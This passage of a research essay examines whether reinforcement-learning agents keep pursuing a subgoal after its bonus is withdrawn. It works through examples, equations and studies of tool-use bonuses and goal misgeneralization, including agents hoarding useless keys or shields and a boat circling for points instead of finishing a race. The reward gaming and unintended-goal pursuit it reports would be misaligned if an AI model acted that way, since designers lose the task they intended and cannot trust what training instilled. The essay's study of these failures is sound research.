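where P is the probability that the agent pursues the subgoal and both agents face the same situation, with no bonus and no use for the subgoal. Suppose the robot fetches the key on 90 of 100 shifts with the doors open, and a comparison robot does so on 8. The difference is 82 percentage points. If the comparison robot fetched it on 85 shifts, perhaps because the hook is in the way and its gripper closes on anything it touches, the difference would be only 5 points, which could easily be chance.

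The comparison robot should have the same network, amount of training and reward for deliveries, and it should have learned its job in a building with open doors. A robot trained behind locked doors without a bonus would also have learned to fetch the key, since it could not deliver anything otherwise. Testing that robot too helps to isolate the effect of the bonus. If it fetches the useless key on 60 shifts, the bonus accounts for 30 of the 82 points, and the rest come from training in which the key was needed.

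For a language model, this kind of comparison takes a lot of compute because the training has to be repeated without the subgoal. The model from before reinforcement learning is a poor substitute because it differs from the finished model in too many ways. For example, it may call fewer tools because it is worse at calling them.

The other control is to check that the subgoal has stopped helping. The designer can program one robot to fetch the key every time and another to ignore it, then compare their deliveries. In the open building, the robot that ignores the key earns 9.23 points and the other earns 9.14, so the key is useless, but fetching it lowers the score by only 0.09 points. For a stricter test, the designer can move the hook twenty moves off the route. A robot that goes there and back for the key then delivers on its fiftieth move and earns only 6.1 points. If a trained robot still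 makes the trip, the designer can no longer attribute this to indifference between two almost equally good routes.

The agent must also be able to tell that the subgoal is useless. Suppose the robot can't see whether the door is open until it gets there, and the door is locked on nine shifts out of ten. At the hook, taking the key is worth 9.5 points. Walking on without it is worth about 9.2 on average, because the robot usually has to come back. Taking the key is therefore the right choice, even on shifts when the door turns out to be open. Those trips don't count as retention, because the robot couldn't have known the door was open when it took the key.

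Researchers can test whether an agent keeps a subgoal after it stops being useful, even if the subgoal never earned its own reward. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Keys were scarce in training, but the test had more keys than boxes. The agent kept collecting keys it didn't need, though it had never received a bonus for collecting them. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

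### The rat and the poisoned pellet

The idea behind the usefulness test comes from animal psychology, where researchers wanted to know whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or because pressing has become automatic. Bouton (2021) describes the standard experiment in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter gives some of the rats pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them sick, so they come to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days. Finally, both groups get the lever back, and the experimenter counts how often they press it.

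If the rats that dislike the pellets press less than the controls, they were pressing to get pellets. If they press just as much, even though they would refuse a pellet, psychologists call the pressing a habit.

During the final test, the lever delivers no pellets to either group. If it did, the rats could learn during the test that pressing now produces something nasty, and the experimenter would be measuring that new learning. Without pellets, a rat can press less from the start only by combining its existing knowledge that the lever produces pellets and that pellets make it sick. The missing food can't explain a difference between the groups because neither group gets any.

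Devaluing a reward is different from withholding it. A rat whose lever stops working still likes pellets but can learn that pressing no longer produces them. Withholding is therefore similar to continued training without the bonus. Devaluation lowers the pellet's value to the rat without changing what the rat knows about the lever.

The parcel robot's open doors reduce the value of the key in a similar way. A trip to the hook still produces a key, but the key is no longer useful. The match isn't perfect, because the robot's delivery keeps its full value, while the rat has lost interest in what it was working for. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes a companion test called contingency degradation, which changes the relationship between an action and its outcome. For instance, an experimenter might hand out pellets whether or not the rat presses the lever. The open doors resemble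 this too, since the robot can now make its delivery whether or not it has fetched the key.

Bouton also found that the number of past rewards is a poor guide to whether a behaviour has become a habit. In one type of experiment, pressing produced food pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Rats that had earned about 1,054 pellets this way still pressed less once they disliked the pellets, although about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit when rats press freely for long sessions. Predictability seemed to be what mattered. With the number of rewards held equal, rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned one during only half the tones did not. Neural networks may not follow the same pattern, but the results suggest that a long history of reward is not enough to infer a habit.

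### What each explanation predicts

An agent may keep pursuing a subgoal it doesn't need for one of three reasons. It may have a habit, a learned response to a situation that it repeats whether or not the result is still worth having. It may value the subgoal terminally (for its own sake). Or it may be seeking reward and believe that the subgoal still earns some. Bonuses could plausibly encourage an agent to value a subgoal terminally, because they directly reward something the designer wanted only as a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's ends with their means in this way.

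In the table below, the columns for the frozen run, continued training and the belief change count only trips to the hook that the deliveries don't require, such as going back for a spare key. They exclude required trips because locked doors give every robot a good reason to make them. The column for the usefulness test counts all trips once the doors are open, with the weights frozen.

| Explanation | Frozen run | Continued training | Belief that the bonus has ended | Usefulness test |
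|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Continues | Continues at first, then fades if the trips cost enough | Continues | Continues if the situation looks familiar |
| Terminal valuation | Continues | Continues at first, but may fade as training changes what the robot values | Continues | Continues, if necessary by an unfamiliar route |
| Reward-seeking | Continues unless the robot finds out that the bonus has ended | Stops when the robot finds out, and may fade before then | Stops | Continues only if the robot believes that keys still earn points |

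The explanations predict the same behaviour in the frozen run unless the robot can find out about the bonus. Continued training doesn't clearly distinguish them either. How fast a behaviour fades depends on the learning method and on how much the behaviour reduces the robot's reward, so a slow decline could reflect a persistent habit or just a detour that reduces the reward very little.

In the usefulness test, a robot that fetched keys only to open doors would stop once it could see that the doors were open. The test is good at identifying agents that treat the subgoal purely as a means to the task. It doesn't separate the other explanations, because a reward-seeking robot that hasn't learned that the bonus has ended will go to the hook as reliably as one with a habit. Convincing the reward-seeking robot that the bonus has ended would remove its reason to go. If a robot still fetched keys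 when it could see that the doors were open and firmly believed that the keys earned nothing, the main remaining explanations would be habit and terminal valuation.

To separate those two, the designer has to change the situation itself, for example by moving the hook to another corridor. A robot with a habit of turning left at the old spot would turn left and find a bare wall, while a robot that valued keys would go looking for one. But a robot might also have a habit of driving towards anything that looks like a key, which would take it to the new hook as well. Putting a crate in front of the hook would reveal more, provided the robot has never had to move a crate to get a key. A robot that pushed the crate aside and took the key would probably be choosing the action for its result.

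Even then, a planner with an outdated reward model would also push the crate aside, because it still predicts a point for the key. The designer could correct that one prediction and run the test again. If the robot then left the crate alone, it had been pushing the crate aside to get the point.

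## How a rewarded subgoal fades when learning continues

Suppose the designer removes the key bonus but keeps training the parcel robot on deliveries. Unnecessary trips to the hook now take time and earn no reward, so they should become rarer. But the decline can be slow, and it may never start if the robot has stopped trying anything else.

### A loop that no longer earns points

Suppose a boat learns by estimating the value of each action, as some agents do. It earns 1 point at every step for circling a lagoon, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The value of circling is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points. Finishing the race is worth 50, so the boat circles.

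Now the points stop, but the boat goes on learning. After each step, it moves its estimate Q part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The reward is 0, but what comes next is more circling, which the boat still values at Q:

new Q = Q + α × (0 + γQ − Q) = Q × (1 − α(1 − γ))

With a learning rate α of 0.1, each update multiplies the estimate by 0.999. The boat starts racing only when the estimate has fallen from 100 to below 50, which takes about 693 updates.

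The estimate falls slowly because each update corrects for only one missing point and relies on the old estimate, which still includes all the later points. If the loop has ten positions with separate estimates, each position gets one update per lap, so the boat needs about 693 laps, or nearly 7,000 steps, to halve its estimates. With γ at 0.9, later points count for less, and an estimate halves in 69 updates. A learner that used the total reward from complete runs would be faster still. It would move its estimate a tenth of the way towards zero after each run, halving it in seven runs.

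The 600 steps the boat spent circling without earning anything follow entirely from the learning rate α, γ and the value of the alternative. The delay doesn't show that the boat had become attached to the targets, since a boat with the same goal but a different learning rate would leave earlier or later.

### Potential-based shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping is a kind of bonus that penalizes an agent for undoing a step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes exactly how this bonus affects a value learner. It compares two learners that have the same experiences. The first starts with the estimates Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential. The second never receives a shaping reward but starts with the estimates Q₀ + Φ(s).

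Let Δ be the total change in an estimate since the start. When the first learner takes action a in state s, receives the task reward r and arrives in state s′, its error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The second learner's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. Since Δ starts at zero for both learners, they make the same update at every step. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which doesn't affect how the actions in a state compare. A learner that chooses by comparing actions therefore behaves the same way in both versions, even if it occasionally tries a random action instead of the best one.

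The second learner starts with a guess about which states are good instead of receiving a bonus, and experience gradually replaces the guess. A designer who wants the help of potential-based shaping without having to withdraw it later can set the starting values, as Wiewiora recommends when the states can be listed in a table. But if these values are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

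Withdrawing the shaping reward from the first learner is less smooth. In the earlier example of the parcel robot behind locked doors, the potential is 1 while the robot holds the key. After full training with shaping, the robot's estimated value is 9.51 points for taking the key and 9.14 for walking on without it. Its estimates for states where it holds the key are all 1 point lower than they would be without shaping, because they include the loss of the potential at the end of the shift.

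When the designer cancels the shaping, the robot's ranking of actions doesn't change at first, so it still takes the key on the next shift. But the pickup no longer earns 0.99, and the estimate for taking the key drifts towards 8.52. With α at 0.1, it drops below 9.14 after five deliveries, and a robot that always takes the higher-valued action would then walk past a key it still needs. Later updates correct the mistake, and the designer could have avoided it by adding Φ(s) to every estimate when the shaping ended. So cancelling a bonus can temporarily suppress a useful subgoal.

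The equivalence doesn't cover a simple bonus of 1 point per pickup, because no choice of starting values can reproduce its effect. A learner that has been repeatedly picking up and dropping the key for that bonus is like the boat in the lagoon. Wiewiora's proof is also limited to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, whereas in a neural network one update changes many estimates at once.

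### Fading in a policy that samples its answers

Language models usually learn by a different route, in which training makes successful answers more probable without estimating the value of each action. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derived an equation for how often such a model uses a tool when only correct answers earn a reward. They treat training as a continuous process in which the probability p of each possible answer to a question changes at the rate

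(R − A) × p

R is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and A is the model's average accuracy. Answers with R above A become more common, and the others become less common. This simplified version of group-based training leaves out details such as limits on the size of each step.

Let I be the share of answers that use the tool, C the accuracy of those answers, and D the accuracy of answers without it. Adding up the rate over all the answers that use the tool gives I × C − I × A, or I(C − A). The average accuracy is A = IC + (1 − I)D, so C − A equals (1 − I)(C − D). Therefore

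İ = I(1 − I)(C − D)

where the dot means the rate of change. Tool use grows if answers with the tool are more often correct than answers without it, and shrinks if they are less often correct. It changes fastest when the model uses the tool about half the time.

Hu and colleagues gave no reward for tool use, but the equation is easy to extend. If every answer that uses the tool earns a bonus b, the average reward for such answers rises from C to C + b, and

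İ = I(1 − I)(C + b − D)

Suppose the tool slightly reduces accuracy, with invented values of C = 0.60, D = 0.66 and b = 0.10. The last bracket is then +0.04, so tool use grows even though it makes the answers worse. When the designer removes the bonus, the bracket becomes −0.06 and tool use starts to shrink immediately.

The decline takes time to become visible. If C and D stay fixed, the odds of using the tool, I/(1 − I), shrink by the same proportion in each unit of time. At 99 percent tool use, the odds are 99 to 1, and they take ln(99)/0.06, or about 77 time units, to fall to even. Reaching even odds would take about 115 units if the bonus had lasted until tool use reached 99.9 percent, and about 154 if it had lasted until 99.99 percent. A model that has had the bonus for longer therefore keeps using the tool for longer, although the equation contains no term for a habit or a preference.

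If C equals D, the last bracket is zero once the bonus ends, and tool use has no tendency to fall. This might apply to a case in *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026). A bonus for using tools in computer tasks raised their use on spreadsheets from 3 to 33 percent within 23 training steps, but accuracy on other tasks didn't change. The calls ran without errors but often achieved nothing. For example, none of 23 attempts to find and replace text by pattern had the intended effect. The bonus stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether tool use would have fallen after its removal. But if the calls neither helped nor harmed, rewarding accuracy alone would not tend to reduce them.

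Holding C and D fixed is a strong assumption. In the original model both rise towards 1, since training favours correct answers whether or not they use the tool. Once nearly every answer is correct, using the tool is no longer a disadvantage. The odds of using it therefore fall by at most a factor of C/D, using their values when the bonus ends. In the example, the odds would fall from 99 to 90, and tool use would stay at 98.9 percent indefinitely.

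### When the alternatives disappear

The factor I(1 − I) also shrinks towards zero as I approaches 100 percent, because a model must skip the tool in some answers to learn that skipping it works better. If it skips the tool in 1 percent of its answers, a group of eight answers to the same question has a 7.7 percent chance of containing at least one without the tool. If it skips the tool once in 10,000 answers, the chance is 0.08 percent.

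When all eight answers in a group use the tool, the bonus raises every score and the group's average by the same amount, so the differences that drive the update stay the same. Removing the bonus doesn't change those differences either. A model that always uses the tool therefore gets no signal from this kind of training that the bonus has ended.

Larger batches help only up to a point. Hu and colleagues collected 2,560 answers for each update. At 99.99 percent tool use, an answer without the tool would appear about once every four updates. It takes around 250 such answers to distinguish a success rate of 66 percent from one of 60 percent with reasonable confidence, and collecting them would take about a thousand updates, whereas their runs lasted 32 or 64.

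A value learner is less likely to get stuck in this way, because it compares each reward with its estimate. The boat's estimate for circling falls every time it circles without scoring, whether or not it tries anything else. But its estimate for the alternative may be poor, because it rarely tried the alternative while the targets gave points. If its estimate for finishing the race is 2 points when the true value is 50, the estimate for circling has to fall to 2 before the boat switches, which takes about 3,900 updates. If its estimate for finishing is zero, the boat will circle indefinitely unless it sometimes explores at random, because an estimate that shrinks by a thousandth of its value with each update never reaches zero.

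Persistence during continued training is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as persistence in a frozen policy. Before attributing it to a habit or a preference, researchers should count how often the agent still tried an alternative. They could also force the agent to try one, for instance by making the tool unavailable for a tenth of the training answers. If tool use then declines quickly, it probably persisted because the agent had explored too little.

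### Vision models that stopped zooming in

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found that a model's use of a zoom tool could either decline or rise to 100 percent in otherwise similar training runs. They started with Mini-o3, a model already trained to zoom in on parts of a picture, and trained it on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes. The model could zoom in or answer directly. When they rewarded only correct answers, the share of answers that used the zoom tool fell from about 20 percent to 2 percent within 80 training steps. Accuracy on a separate set of 5,250 questions rose from 54.5 percent for the original Mini-o3 to 59.2 percent.

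In another run, correct answers earned an extra reward if the model had zoomed in at least once. Zooming rose to 100 percent of answers, but accuracy reached only 59.9 percent, a gain of 0.7 points. Even this gain is doubtful because the model Kim and colleagues used to identify which option each answer had chosen disagreed with human checkers on 2.3 percent of the sampled answers from the run without the bonus and 6.25 percent from the run with it. On a different test of depth perception, the model trained with the bonus scored 74.5 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for the model trained without it.

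The same pattern appeared with other questions and another model. Without a bonus, tool use on a set of 6,000 spatial questions started at about 40 percent and again fell almost to zero. A different model with a wider range of tools, trained on questions about medical scans, also used its tools less and less without a bonus, but it almost always used them when there was one.

According to the equation for tool use, a decline means that answers with the tool earned less on average than answers without it. Kim and colleagues suspect that zooming is at a disadvantage because it makes answers longer and adds steps that can go wrong. Tool use declined even though they had already adjusted the training to reduce any preference for short answers, so length alone probably doesn't explain it.

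Zooming had still been useful while the model was learning. A model that could never zoom, in training or in testing, reached 58.1 percent, about a point less than the one that stopped zooming during training. The best result, 62.9 percent, came from adding an entropy term, which rewards a model for keeping its output varied. This model also ended up using the zoom tool in only 3 percent of its answers. The same term didn't help a model without the tool. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which supports learning and can then be removed.

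They also tested a bonus that switches itself off. It depends on how often the model already uses the tool on a given question:

bonus = weight × max(target rate − current rate, 0)

Once the model reaches the target rate, using the tool earns nothing extra. Tool use still climbed to almost 100 percent within 20 steps and stayed high. If the target was well below 100 percent, as seems likely for a bonus of this design, the model kept zooming in after this stopped earning a bonus. That would fit the explanation that it had stopped sampling answers without the tool. But this is weak evidence about what happens when a reward is removed, because the bonus would have returned whenever tool use dropped below the target.

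### The same training with three different outcomes

Hu and colleagues varied what a vision-language model learned before reinforcement learning. They trained the same starting model separately on three sets of 2,000 worked examples to imitate. The examples that used tools to zoom in on a picture or run code had one tool call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. Each resulting model then went through the same 32 reinforcement learning updates, which rewarded only correct answers.

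| Tool calls per example | Tool use before and after | Effect of tools on accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

The last column compares each model's accuracy when it was free to use tools with its accuracy when it had none. All three models ended with 66 to 68 percent accuracy with tools available, so the final scores don't reveal the difference in behaviour. Tool use fell most where tools had lowered accuracy the most at the start, as the equation predicts. The examples with many calls averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the examples with a single call. Hu and colleagues suggest that the third model had learned to call tools often without learning when they help.

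Their figures also provide a rough check on whether C and D behave as if they were fixed. Suppose the third model's direct answers were initially about 63.5 percent accurate, as they were with the tools removed. Its overall accuracy of 43.5 percent then implies that its answers with tools were right only about 24 percent of the time. If C and D could both rise freely, as in the original model, tool use should have levelled off at about 28 percent, but it fell to 5 percent. The calculation treats all questions as alike, but it suggests that fixed rates describe the decline better, perhaps because a network that learns to answer one question directly becomes more likely to answer others directly.

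Tools also did less damage as training went on, which should slow the decline. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in two other vision models. Reinforcement learning mostly improved what the models could do without the zoom tool and reduced the errors the tool caused. It did little to help them use the tool to correct their own mistakes.

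A decline can also reverse. Hu and colleagues trained another model on only the multi-call examples with the most reasoning before each call, and extended the reinforcement learning to 64 updates. Its tool use fell from 58 percent to 3 percent by the 16th update, then recovered to 19 percent by the end. By the 32nd update, having tools available raised its accuracy slightly. Over the same 64 updates, tool use fell from 60 percent to 0.12 percent in the model trained on all the multi-call examples. A batch of 2,560 answers still contains about 75 that use a tool when the rate is 3 percent, enough to reinforce the successful ones, but only about three when the rate is 0.12 percent.

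Both studies show how a trained behaviour can fade when reinforcement learning rewards only the outcome, but neither gave a model a bonus for using tools and then withdrew it partway through training. Kim and colleagues either gave the bonus for the whole run or never gave it. The only thing they switched off early was the entropy term, and accuracy was nearly as high as when they kept it on. Hu and colleagues never gave a bonus for tool use, which their models had learned by imitation. Tool use that a bonus had driven to 100 percent would be much harder to unlearn, because the model would have almost no answers without the tool to compare it with.

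### Bonuses that designers withdrew

Designers who do withdraw a bonus often lower it gradually, as Moonshot did with Kimi's bonuses for subagents. In the equation for tool use, with the same invented numbers as before, suppose the bonus declines steadily from 0.10 to zero over 100 time units, starting when tool use is at 99 percent. For the first 40 units the bonus still outweighs the loss of accuracy, and tool use keeps growing. When the bonus reaches zero, tool use is still at 97 percent. It falls to 50 percent after another 60 units, or 160 in all, compared with 77 after a sudden stop. A slow withdrawal gives the model more time to learn to use the tool well, but it also prolongs a behaviour that never becomes useful.

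Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used a gradual withdrawal to train simulated bodies to compete against each other. In their sumo game, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. Agents that can't yet stand hardly ever win by accident, so they first need a dense reward, which pays a little at every step:

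reward = w × dense reward + (1 − w) × reward for winning or losing

The weight w on the dense reward falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in a penalty-kick game, so the dense reward applies for only about 10 to 15 percent of a typical run. In sumo, it rewards agents for standing upright and staying close to the centre of the ring, and penalises effort and hard impacts.

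For comparison, other agents kept receiving the full dense reward along with the reward for winning. In sumo they learned to stand and move towards the centre, and little else. In the penalty-kick game, the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and the defender learned to stand but not to defend. Agents whose dense reward had ended clearly beat them. In sumo, some of these stronger agents knocked opponents down with their heads, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged.

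This is good evidence that a bonus can hold an agent back while it lasts and that an agent can move on after it ends. It provides little evidence about whether agents retain a subgoal that no longer helps, because standing upright near the centre makes a wrestler harder to beat and so remained useful throughout. Bansal and colleagues don't report how much time the agents spent near the centre before and after the dense reward ended. They also couldn't compare these agents with competent ones that had never received the dense reward, because learning failed without it.

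Later projects with several competing agents used the same approach and measured success in the same way. *CompetEvo* (2024) lowers its dense reward to zero on an almost identical schedule. In *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023), agents that learned only from winning and losing won no games, and agents trained only on a dense reward levelled off at a win rate of about 50 percent. Replacing the dense reward in two stages, first with a reward for owning more cities and then with one for winning, raised the win rate to more than 90 percent. Any habits left over from the dense reward did not prevent this improvement, but we can't tell from a win rate whether the agents still performed some of the old steps unnecessarily.

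Removing the bonus completely doesn't turn an agent into one that never had it. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) states this alongside a theorem about a bonus that shrinks to zero on a fixed schedule. Once the schedule ends, the bonus no longer affects new updates, but the earlier updates remain in the weights.

Some designers now end a bonus based on the agent's progress. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proposes a schedule that gives only one extra reward at a time, partly to suppress gaming. It regularly tests the model on questions outside the training set and uses only that score to determine when to start or end a reward. Such a schedule would end a bonus that had stopped helping, but it wouldn't detect a leftover behaviour that didn't lower the score.

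*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent case of a withdrawn tool reward. For the first 200 steps, the researchers rewarded their vision model for using tools accurately, such as zooming in on the right object or turning a picture the right way up, but not for answering the question. For the next 200 steps, they rewarded only correct answers in the required format. They separated the two stages because models that received both rewards together often reverted to reasoning in text alone.

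The model kept using its tools after the tool rewards ended, and typically used them more as the second stage went on. A model trained on answers alone often skipped them. But the tools were useful. On documents that the researchers had randomly rotated or flipped, the two-stage model scored 77.3 and the answers-only model scored 62.6. When tools help this much, C is greater than D, and tool use should grow without any bonus. On questions about tables, the two models scored about the same, 70.2 and 70.6, so it would be useful to know how often each used tools there.

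Dong and colleagues report which tools the model chose. Rotations and flips made up about two thirds of its tool calls on the document tests, where most pictures needed turning, but only about 2 percent on the chart tests, where pictures were in their normal orientation. So the model had not simply learned to rotate everything because rotating had once earned a reward. It is unknown whether the share on the chart tests would have been lower without that reward, because the researchers don't report tool choices for the model trained on answers alone.

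## Agents that keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer helps

The subgoal usually remained useful after Dong and colleagues, among others, withdrew a bonus, so their experiments can't show whether an agent will keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer helps. Two experiments from 2022 test this more directly, though with small networks playing simple games. In each, researchers trained an agent in an environment where an intermediate step was necessary, froze its weights, and tested it in one where the step was useless. Neither agent had received a bonus for the step.

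### More keys than chests

The experiment with keys and boxes that Ngo and colleagues describe comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The boxes were chests in a maze, and opening one used up a key and earned a reward. Collecting keys earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

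In the test mazes, the agent made extra trips to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. These trips earned no reward and delayed the remaining rewards. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, while a chest remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues report that the average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but they do not report how many surplus keys the agent took.

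The number of chests an agent can open is limited by the keys it can collect or the chests in the maze, whichever is fewer. In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, for example, every key lets the agent open one more chest, so an agent that simply collects keys and opens chests along the way does very well. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, the agent can use only five of the keys. It never encountered surplus keys in training, so training never corrected a tendency to collect them all.

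The tendency developed without a bonus. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a chest opened 20 moves after the agent picks up a key still adds 98 percent of its reward to the return from that pickup, and training therefore reinforced picking up keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was also easier to learn than opening chests, because it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress.

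### Shields after the monsters are gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent on a 14 by 14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. It loses 1 point when it collides with a monster unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. It gets no points for picking up a shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

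The main agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. Shah and colleagues then tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, so the agent spent much of the test on boards without monsters, which it had rarely seen in training. It kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

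For comparison, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps had experienced boards without monsters, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. The extra shields are therefore unlikely to be the result of one unusual training run or of agents running into shields by chance.

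The agent trained on short episodes failed only partly. It still collected some apples, and its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

This kind of persistence can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each example, a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?" before answering. This behavior came from the examples in the prompt, with no reward for asking and no change to the model's weights.

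### Losing reward under a correct rule

Both experiments are examples of goal misgeneralization, because the agents competently pursued an unintended goal even though their training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour there make sense as the pursuit of some other goal, so agents that simply break down don't count. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent that goal internally or want to pursue it.

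An agent that games its reward scores highly on it, but an agent with this failure scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The CoastRunners boat would have lost points if it had stopped circling, whereas an agent that collects useless keys would earn its rewards sooner if it stopped collecting them. Langosco and colleagues use the same difference in score to distinguish exploiting a badly chosen reward from misgeneralizing a goal.

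The remedies differ too, because the rewards for chests and apples needed no correction. According to Shah and colleagues, the feedback in such cases is accurate but compatible with more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two problems can also occur together, when a designer specifies a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly.

These experiments show that an agent can keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer helps, even if it isn't gaming its reward. They don't show what happens when a designer removes a shaping reward, because neither experiment used one. Keys and shields were valuable in training only because they led to chests and to fewer collisions. So neither experiment meets the full definition of retention, which requires that the subgoal once had its own reward.

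These cases help to interpret any future test of withdrawing a bonus. The keys-and-chests agent is a real counterpart to the imagined parcel robot that trained behind locked doors without a bonus. So if an agent collects useless keys after a bonus ends, the bonus may not have caused the behaviour, although it might well make the tendency stronger.

We also can't tell from these results how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

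### Replications and remedies

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a game where the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and added a baseline program that always moves or jumps to the right. The baseline reached the coin in 55.5 percent of the test levels, compared with 59.1 percent for the trained agent. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and pits, so there's little sign that it was aiming for the coin.

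Armstrong and colleagues then used a proprietary method to generate two guesses at the true goal: reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The method compared the training levels with pictures from the new levels, without using any rewards from them. A person could choose the correct guess by comparing two images. After further training on that guess, the agent reached the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two guesses, without human help, reached it in 65.4 percent.

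Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests experiment on a smaller grid in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Only chests earned a reward. Ordinary mazes had three keys and ten chests, and test mazes had ten keys and three chests. The researchers also varied the share of training mazes with surplus keys. With standard training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10 percent of the training mazes had a surplus, compared with the 2 percent that had been enough in CoinRun.

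They explain why training with a small share of surplus-key mazes can fail. Suppose the best possible return in any maze is at most 1, and 1 percent of the training mazes have surplus keys. An agent that earns nothing in those mazes but plays perfectly in the rest still has an average return within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent, which may do very badly when every maze has surplus keys. The argument shows that training can produce this failure, but not that the failure is likely.

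Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded how many keys the agents carried, to check that low scores reflected a preference for keys and not general incompetence. There were at most three chests to open, so an agent with more than three keys had collected too many. The key counts followed the same pattern as the scores. They also trained an agent only on mazes with surplus keys. Its performance was the best guide to what was achievable in those mazes, but it did worse than the other agents in mazes with few keys and many chests. So it hadn't learned to open as many chests as possible in every maze either.

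Their remedy is to look for training mazes in which the agent does much worse than it could. For a policy π in maze m, the regret is

regret = (best possible return in m) − (return of π in m)

A second program picks mazes with high regret for further training. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys has high regret in mazes with surplus keys, so the program should give it more of these mazes until it improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its return will be within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of mazes the program could have chosen.

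In practice, the program has to estimate the best possible return. One version used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze. In mazes with few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimate was too low and the agent's mistakes looked small. With this estimate, the more flexible of the two maze-selection methods did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests, the same method was robust even when only one training maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. They used the exact calculation to represent better estimates than current methods can provide.

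### Habit, preference or failure to notice

More varied training reduces the problem, but we can't tell from this what caused it. The training could weaken a habit, change what the agent values or teach it to recognise when a key is useless. The usefulness test doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

Behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them: the situation is fully observable, the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. An agent that chases keys on the edge of the screen probably doesn't generalize perfectly.

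If the persistence is a habit, seeing a key triggers movement towards it. This would explain why the agent chased keys in its inventory, whereas a desire to possess keys would not, because it already had them. But an agent that mistook the inventory pictures in the corner for keys in the maze would chase them whether it acted from habit or desire. A better test would be to put a picture of a key where the agent had already learned that it couldn't pick anything up. Repeated trips to the picture would favour the habit explanation.

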